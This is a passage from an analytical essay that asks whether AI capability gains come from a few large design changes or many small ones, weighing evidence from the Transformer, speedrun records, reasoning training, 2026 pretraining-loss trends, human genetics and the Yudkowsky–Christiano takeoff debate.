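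Scale also affects how much a single discovery could help an AI that improves itself, the scenario Yudkowsky described. Most of the Transformer's value appeared after its invention, as developers trained larger models. An AI that made a similar discovery without extra hardware would get only the gain available at its present scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further improvement until there is enough compute to use them. Davidson agrees that this makes rapid self-improvement less likely, but he thinks the effect is small. He expects that companies measure progress against their own recent models, and that compute grows too little between those models to inflate the measured gain much.

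### Is the Transformer one change?

The Transformer combined several existing ideas, although it looks like the kind of single large innovation that Hanson said would shift his view. Researchers had introduced its attention mechanism in 2014, shortcut connections between layers in 2015 and a method of stabilizing layers in 2016. The Transformer's boldest change was to drop the running summary and rely on attention. Even counted separately, these parts are only a handful of changes, so the Transformer is the best evidence so far for the few-change claim, at least for efficiency.

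The handful of changes produced the factor of 352 only together with work that made such large training runs possible. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that many smaller changes to models have mattered most for this work. As models grow, calculations become unstable and memory runs out, and much research consists of removing such obstacles one by one. These changes may have little compute-equivalent gain in a small model, but a large one could not be trained without them.

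Patel and Han also compared the gains from newer training text and newer model designs, a comparison that Gundlach's experiments left out. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025. Newer text brought a gain of 12.0, and newer model designs brought 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variance in test scores.

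Better text changes what a system learns rather than its architecture, so this result gives little support to the claim that AI improved through a few large design changes. The text also improved in several ways at once. In 2019, a standard collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

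### Speed records for a small model

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, many people try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight graphics processors as quickly as possible. Keller Jordan, who organizes the competition, publishes each record with the changes that produced it.

| Record | Date | Training time | Main change |
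|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and encoding of word order |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimizer, Muon |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several small changes to the network |
| 9 | November 2024 | 8.2 minutes | New shortcut connections and other adjustments |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster attention over longer stretches of text |
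| 20 | January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several small changes to the network and the code |

In eight months, 19 improvements made training 15 times as fast. The average improvement increased the speed by about 15%, and the largest by 47%. The four largest account for half of the total speedup, measured in doublings, but none produced a gain close to the Transformer's. Muon, the competition's best-known invention, increased the speed by only 26% when it first appeared. Participants kept finding new ideas long afterwards, including a different arrangement of attention at record 58.

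The list is a biased sample of possible changes. It leaves out failed ideas, and some of the gains came from faster software or less precise arithmetic instead of better learning. The competitors started with a Transformer, so the largest known improvement could not appear in the list. Because the model never gets bigger, the competition can't reward a change that helps only larger models. But some of its results do carry over to larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters.

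Gundlach's results and the speed records are compatible. A rare major design change can contribute more than all the small improvements combined. Between such changes, progress comes from many small improvements, much as many small genetic effects add up to the differences between people.

### Training models to reason

The clearest large change since the Transformer is the use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, models learn to reason at greater length, check their results and try another approach when one fails.

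OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a difficult exam for American school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning directly to an existing model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

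DeepSeek's network had the same architecture before and after, so the change was in training, not in architecture as defined here. It also had little effect on prediction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

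The method depends heavily on what the model can already do. In 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 20 tries will produce about three correct solutions to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million tries will almost certainly produce none. The basic method of reinforcement learning was already decades old, but it needed models that could sometimes reason correctly. When DeepSeek tried the same training on a smaller model from another company, that model scored 47%. As Raschka puts it, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) similarly describes most other methods as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

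Reasoning training also needed problems whose answers a computer could check, and enough compute to generate long solutions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developers made several related changes within a few months. They used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and gave them more compute for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but these models cost much more to run.

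Epoch AI found that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which suggests that progress sped up and stayed faster. That date is five months before o1's release, so either the estimate is imprecise or something else contributed to the speedup. Progress didn't speed up on another index, built from programming tasks that give a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

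In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum writer nostalgebraist noticed that the acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. He suggests that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reasoning training. If he is right, one new method had a large effect at both companies. But a single improvement would raise the level of capability once and leave the later pace unchanged. Keeping up twice the pace requires further work, such as writing new problems and adding compute, so the method probably made many later gains possible.

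### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

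METR, which measures what AI systems can do, analysed the 13 published values. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.15, the difference between GPT-4 and the model that began making mathematical discoveries, would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate.

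The factor of seven is uncertain and could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions concerns that OpenAI's models don't all divide text into tokens the same way, which can affect the loss, and that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

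The contrast is partly due to slow progress beforehand. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. One exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that had a lower loss but disappointed many users. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, describes how its reception added to doubts about whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile.

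The most detailed public explanation comes from another forum writer, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. gw proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used its spare compute for larger runs. As evidence, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the best explanation so far.

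If gw is right, the acceleration came from many ordinary improvements that happened to arrive together. One major discovery would produce the same sudden bend in a chart of losses by release date. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger runs. No public evidence currently identifies a single change behind the acceleration.

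AI itself may have helped. METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of a recent speed-up in research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half after accounting for the extra compute that the company gave its researchers. Neither figure is about OpenAI. But if AI speeds up research in general, developers should find more improvements of every size, so faster progress would not mean that a few changes caused it.

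A faster fall in loss also doesn't necessarily mean a faster rise in ability. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability show no matching acceleration in 2026. Researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use additional tokens when answering, so test scores can improve while loss stays almost the same, and the reverse may also happen. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

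In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate progress due to better prediction from other progress in 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal prediction loss, newer ones scored higher on Epoch AI's index, by about 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of the leading companies' private models.

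### How quickly AI crossed the human range

Programs took about forty years to cross most of the human range in chess and 25 in Go. In the quiz game Jeopardy, according to AI Impacts, a program went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best players in two or three years, but that is only the top of the range. In mathematics, programs crossed more of the range, and did so much faster.

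| Date | Result in mathematics | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | OpenAI's system solves 55% of a set of school word problems | A small group of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60% |
| March 2023 | OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance test | Better than about 89% of test-takers |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems score 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Silver medal, though some solutions took up to three days |
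| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each score 35 out of 42 within the normal time limit | Gold medal |
| December 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Mathematicians had failed to settle it for decades |

The last result, which Techkoll also reported, concerns spaces that can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere. The conjecture held that they must also match the sphere smoothly, without creases. In just over five years, AI went from performing slightly worse than a group of schoolchildren to solving a major research problem. That is far slower than the overnight crossing Alexander imagined, but much closer to the forecast of a quick crossing than progress in chess was.

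These tests don't form a single scale. A system can do well in competitions and still be poor at choosing research problems, and solving one famous problem doesn't show that AI is better than mathematicians at everything they do. Computers could calculate faster than any person long before 2021, but each test in the table requires some reasoning. By 2026, AI systems were being compared with the best mathematicians in the world.

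AI systems can improve quickly even when the gains come from many changes. Between 2021 and 2026, developers built larger models, improved the training text, introduced reasoning training and let models spend longer on each problem. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that reasoning training was especially important. No one has repeated all of this development with one of the changes left out, so we can't say how much each contributed.

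The climb also took a great deal of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown more than a thousandfold in five years. Most of the training compute ever used would then have gone into crossing the human range, and very little into reaching the level of a child. In chess, hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become about a million times faster over forty years, so mathematics may have needed less growth in compute than chess, as well as less time. The comparison is loose because chess programs used most of their compute while playing, and language models use much of theirs in training. The small-distance claim is about design work, which neither years nor compute measures, and the number of people doing that work also grew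 rapidly.

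## How far the biological evidence carries over to AI design

Experiments on AI systems cover only the changes that developers have tried. Biology could add evidence about changes they haven't tried, but only if brains and AI systems improve in similar ways. Most of the differences between them suggest that human genetics understates how much a few changes could improve an AI system, though none of these differences shows that changes with large effects exist.

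### What corresponds to a gene

A genome is far too small to list a brain's connections, so genes must contain rules for wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the human genome at about a billion bits and estimates that listing every connection in the cortex would take about a million times as many. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Genetic variants resemble weights in that there are many of them and each has little effect, but they are not a close counterpart, because each weight describes a single connection.

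Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks. The larger one recognized handwritten digits and had about 600,000 weights. The smaller one, which had about 2,000, represented the genome. It calculated how strong the connection between any two neurons in the larger network should be from the neurons' labels. The researchers trained the larger network for a few steps, fitted the smaller one to the result, rebuilt the larger network from the smaller one, and repeated the cycle. The rebuilt network eventually recognized 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for an ordinary network after full training.

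Each number in the smaller network affects many connections, so changing one can have a much larger effect than changing a single weight. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated in a similar way had much simpler wiring but did as well on two tasks as networks trained directly.

Neither experiment shows that such a change would improve general ability. The artificial genome for digits gave no advantage when the task changed to recognizing clothes. With a deeper network, Shuvaev and colleagues got some benefit on a new task when they reused only the layers nearest the input. Even on the original task, the compressed network learned no faster, though it started ahead.

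AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests a better match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI as broadly capable as a person). He compares the genome to the code for training and running an AI system, a lifetime of learning to the training itself, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Some of the code defines how the system learns, while some only sets hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, which developers can adjust without changing the method.

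| A genetic variant is like a change to | What polygenic differences would suggest about AI |
|---|---|
| A trained weight | Very little, since developers redesign systems without editing single weights |
| A hyperparameter | Fine-tuning a working design brings many small gains |
| A line of code that defines the method | Small edits to the method bring small gains, but a rewrite might not |

Most of the common genetic variants probably resemble small changes to hyperparameters, because people who carry different ones still have the same general brain design. The genes that everyone shares are more like the code that defines the method. If so, the fact that test scores are polygenic is evidence about tuning an existing design, but little evidence about replacing part of it.

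Tuning may also take fewer changes than the number of variants suggests. If 10,000 variants each slightly lengthen or shorten the period in which an embryo produces neurons, an engineer could change the length of that period directly. The engineer would have no such shortcut if the variants affect thousands of separate mechanisms, as Hanson would expect.

AI researchers and geneticists also count changes differently. An AI researcher would call a new design idea one change even if it took 300 lines of code, while a geneticist counting the edits would get at least 300. Thousands of differences in DNA could therefore be compatible with a few ideas, if they had arisen together as parts of one plan. Common variants don't fit that description, since they arose separately and mostly act independently. The changes that separate humans from chimpanzees might fit it better, because later ones could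 build on earlier ones.

### Small steps and whole designs

Natural selection favours a mutation only if it helps its carriers straight away, and even then the mutation spreads slowly. Yudkowsky uses two standard results from population genetics to show how slowly. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction *s* more children than average, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2*s*. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 2 × 13.1/0.03, or about 875 generations, which is roughly 25,000 years in humans.

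Engineers can put a 3% improvement into the next version of their product. They can also plan several steps ahead and build something whose parts are useless on their own. Yudkowsky infers that, at any given level of ability, further progress should be no harder for engineers than for natural selection, although natural selection has a long head start.

Yudkowsky's figures understate the speed of evolution because they describe a single mutation, and selection can act on many at once. If a thousand useful mutations are spreading at any time and each takes 875 generations, an average of more than one finishes spreading per generation. Improvements that depend on each other accumulate much more slowly. The human line has had about 240,000 generations since it separated from the chimpanzee line, enough for only about 270 mutations in a row if each has to spread before the next can start. Yudkowsky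 thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even though selection for intelligence probably became much stronger. That favours the small-distance claim, but 270 successive mutations are far more than a handful, and many others could have spread alongside them.

The forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* objects that genetic change isn't always a random error. Bacteria, for example, can take in DNA that already works in other bacteria. Human ancestors got working genes from other species much less often, but duplication gave them spare copies of their own genes, including the copies that became ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL.

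Engineers may also find different things hard than evolution did. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) advised AI researchers to aim for the intelligence of a mouse first. He knew of no fundamental principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks, so he thought language and reasoning might be only a small step further. AI systems have since reached research-level mathematics without first being able to do what a mouse can do. Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that engineers and evolution move up the same scale of ability, which doesn't seem to be true.

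Even if engineers have an easier path than evolution did, it may take many steps. Foresight makes large gains from a few design changes more plausible mainly because it lets engineers make improvements that work only when complete.

The brain had to evolve from parts that were useful when they first spread. An engineer who copied those parts in a different order might see little benefit until the copy was nearly complete, so the same small evolutionary steps could look like one sudden breakthrough in AI.

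### Energy, birth and chips

A mutation can improve thinking and still disappear because it uses too much energy or makes birth more dangerous. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Upright Citizens*, walking upright reshaped the human pelvis, so babies have to be born early, while they are small enough to fit through it. A typical pregnancy for a primate of our kind would last about 18 months. Other researchers think the mother's energy supply sets the limit instead. In either case, a mutation that enlarged the brain before birth could be harmful, however much it helped later.

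Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* also raises the possibility that thermodynamics limits any intelligence built from neurons. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told the magazine that he had never seen the question discussed, even in science fiction. If human brains are close to such a limit, the lack of mutations that greatly raise intelligence may be due to the limits of neurons rather than a general difficulty in improving minds.

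A brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. A mutation that doubled the brain's energy use would have been a heavy burden on a hunter-gatherer, but an AI developer might double a system's power use for a large gain in ability. Human variation therefore gives too low an estimate of how many changes would be worthwhile in AI.

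Developers use much of this freedom to change a model's size, though. A developer can double the number of layers by editing one number, while a brain that doubled in size would also need a larger skull and a better blood supply. This makes large gains from a few edits more likely in AI, but gains from size don't support the claim that a few design changes could produce large gains, because changing a model's size doesn't change its architecture.

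Chips also favour designs that would not necessarily suit a brain. Unlike an LSTM, the Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, so it makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Part of its advantage comes from this fit with the hardware, which no study of brains could have revealed.

### A young design under strong selection

Vertebrate brains have been evolving for about 500 million years, while the Transformer dates from 2017. This difference might matter for a reason Fisher gave in 1930, when he compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. A large random turn of the knob will nearly always make things worse if the focus is almost right, but has almost an even chance of improving it if the focus is far off.

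In Fisher's model, each trait is a dimension and one combination of traits is best. Suppose there are 100 traits and a random change moves a design by one unit. If the design is two units from the best point, the change has about a 0.6% chance of bringing it closer. If it is 20 units away, the chance is about 40%. A young design that is far from its best form may therefore have many more large improvements left than an old one.

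AI development also resembles dog breeding more than it resembles evolution in a large, settled population. Breeders protect dogs that would die in the wild. Similarly, developers can keep a change that greatly improves a model's reasoning but makes it worse at something else, because they can compensate with more training or a separate tool. Natural selection would often remove such a change.

But strong selection uses up large effects quickly. Once every dog in a breed carries the same variant for small size, breeders can gain nothing more from it. Researchers have been trying to improve the Transformer since 2017, and most of the published changes that Narang's team tested made no meaningful difference. The Transformer may already be well tuned, even if AI as a whole is young. We might then expect large gains when developers adopt a new design, followed by many smaller ones as they refine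 it.

### Christiano's argument

Deliberate selection is also the basis for an influential argument against using chimpanzees and humans as a guide to AI. Christiano made it in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or building up shared knowledge, because their success depends little on these abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved the abilities could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Even among early humans, passing on knowledge helped the group a great deal but brought little benefit to the person who did it.

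AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout development. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they will probably adopt it while their systems are still weak. Christiano therefore expects AI to become useful more smoothly than human ancestors did.

He accepts that a few changes could have transformed chimpanzees, but he doubts that AI developers would take long to find such changes.

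When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that selecting for general ability should make progress look "at least somewhat different". But he thought the rise of humans was also evidence about how minds work, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants. He argued that natural selection had added "not too many" genes to a chimpanzee, so a small addition to a mind's design must be able to let it work in many new fields at once.

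This is much closer to the few-change claim than his 2013 phrase "any number of neural tweaks". Whether it is the same claim depends on what he means by "not too many". Comparisons of human and chimpanzee genomes are compatible with anything from a few dozen important changes to thousands.

Yudkowsky also denied that a system with 95% of the right ideas should have a large part of the effect. He said that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. In his view, DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods but played Go far better than expected from the trend. He picked these examples because they were sudden, so they show that jumps can happen but not how often they do.

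Ngo gives only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue all the simple and powerful changes available to them. As a precedent for neglecting such changes, he points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early form of them in the book *Perceptrons*.

A design change that developers overlook for years may have a larger effect when they adopt it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. If researchers had discovered the Transformer after two more tenfold increases, the immediate gain would have been nearly six times as large. Ngo is unsure how common this pattern is, because more compute can also make a clever idea less necessary.

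He also gives a 50% chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Culture may be of little use to an animal until its memory, reasoning and social skills are good. If so, the rise of humans would not have been much smoother if evolution had selected for culture from the beginning. AI could then make a similar jump even if developers overlooked nothing.

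One reader thought Christiano's argument needed both of Ngo's propositions to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Ngo didn't change his own view by nearly that much, because he thought such a narrow calculation left out most of what mattered.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He said that evolution had missed culture because it was not selecting for it, not because it searched badly. He would expect fairly smooth AI progress even if developers searched no better than evolution, as long as they kept selecting systems for their usefulness.

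So far, the history of AI mostly supports Christiano on this point. The Transformer's main components date from 2014 to 2016, so researchers combined them within about a year of having them all. Reinforcement learning was decades old before developers used it to train reasoning models, but it needed models that could already solve some of the problems, so the delay may not have been an oversight. This evidence is limited because it can't include any simple change that researchers are still overlooking.

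*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives another reason to treat humans as a special case. Each generation of animals performs many billions of steps of learning, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies, and natural selection passes on only a slight change in inherited traits. Human ancestors advanced quickly once they could keep more of what each generation learned. AI developers have never had to start over, because they can save a trained model and train its successors on centuries of human writing. If Pope is right, much of the human jump came from a one-time gain that AI systems already have.

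### A special architecture or a larger general learner

What we can learn from the comparison with chimpanzees also depends on what changed in the human brain. One view is that humans gained a mechanism that other apes lack, and the other is that human and chimpanzee brains learn in much the same way, but ours are larger and have a richer culture to learn from.

The forum essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defends a strong version of the second view. It proposes that the genome supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small set of simple circuits, and that the brain learns all its other important mental algorithms. It contrasts this with evolved modularity, the view that genes specify many special-purpose mental algorithms.

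AI gives the general-learner view some support, since developers have used the same basic Transformer design for text, images and protein structures. Zador's comparison with mice also supports it, but he argues that much animal behaviour is innate. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own. The genome's small size doesn't rule out innate behaviour, because Shuvaev's 2,000 numbers were enough to give a network a specific skill before training.

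In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky sketched the special-mechanism view by supposing that chimpanzees already have imagination, concepts, memories of events and learned skills, and that adding some form of reflection produces a human. If literally true, this would be excellent evidence for the few-change claim. But researchers have not found a separate mechanism for reflection that only humans have, and the best-studied human-specific genes affect the number of neurons and their connections more generally.

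If humans are mostly larger general learners, the jump from chimpanzees gives little support to the claim that a few design changes can produce large AI gains, because size and culture explain most of that jump. The claim could still be true if one learning method produces most of a general learner's abilities, since a better method could then improve all of them at once. Byrnes expects this kind of progress. He argues that learning methods rest on simple principles that people can understand, and he expects future inventions to improve on the Transformer as it improved on earlier designs. Progress could still be slow, because a simple method can take many years to find.

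Comparing the LSTM with the Transformer suggests that the two views are less opposed than they sound. Both designs are general learners and improve with scale, but the Transformer improves faster. Something similar may have happened in evolution. A distant ancestor may have had a better brain design whose full benefit appeared only when brains became large.

### How strong the genetic evidence is

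Bayes' rule is a way to estimate how much the polygenic results should change somebody's mind. It multiplies the starting odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Even if the few-change claim is true of AI, differences in human test scores would probably still be polygenic, because selection tends to leave few large-effect genetic differences in a population and because AI developers can make changes that evolution can't. Suppose the probability of polygenic results is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so polygenic results would lower a 50% probability that the claim is true to about 48%, and an 80% probability to about 78%.

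The shift would be larger if large effects were more likely to show up in the differences between people. Suppose again that the claim is true, and let *h* be the chance that those differences would show no sign of it. If they would show no sign, the probability of polygenic results is 0.99, as before. If they would show some sign, let the probability be 0.05, because the scans should have found some variants with large effects. The overall probability is then 0.99*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*).

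| Chance that large effects would be hidden (*h*) | Probability of polygenic results if the claim is true | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 13% |

The last row is justified only if selection on intelligence and its side effects has been too weak to keep large effects rare, and if the best changes to an AI design resemble mutations that people could carry today. Both assumptions look doubtful. Variants that affect brain-related traits seem to be under stronger selection than most, and a human population can't contain anything like the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The first row therefore seems closest to the truth.

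Once one association study has established that scores are polygenic, further studies add very little on this question, because selection would hide large effects from all of them in the same way. Five independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.91, would together lower a 50% probability to 38%. Because the studies are not independent in this respect, the actual drop would be smaller.

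Christiano used Bayesian reasoning to limit how much the rapid rise of humans, the opposite evidence, should change anyone's mind. Suppose that intelligence normally improves smoothly, like most technologies, but there is a 30% chance that evolution produced a sudden rise anyway because it had not been selecting for the relevant abilities. The rise of humans then had a probability of at least 0.3 under this theory. Its probability under any rival theory is at most 1, so this evidence can multiply the odds in favour of the rival by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Someone who gave the rival a 50% chance beforehand should raise that to 77% at most.

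Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few inconvenient facts often deserve a low initial probability. If Christiano's explanation had a probability of 5%, the limit would be a factor of 20, enough to raise even odds to 95%. The rise of humans could therefore be much stronger evidence than polygenic test scores, but how much stronger depends on a probability that Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on.
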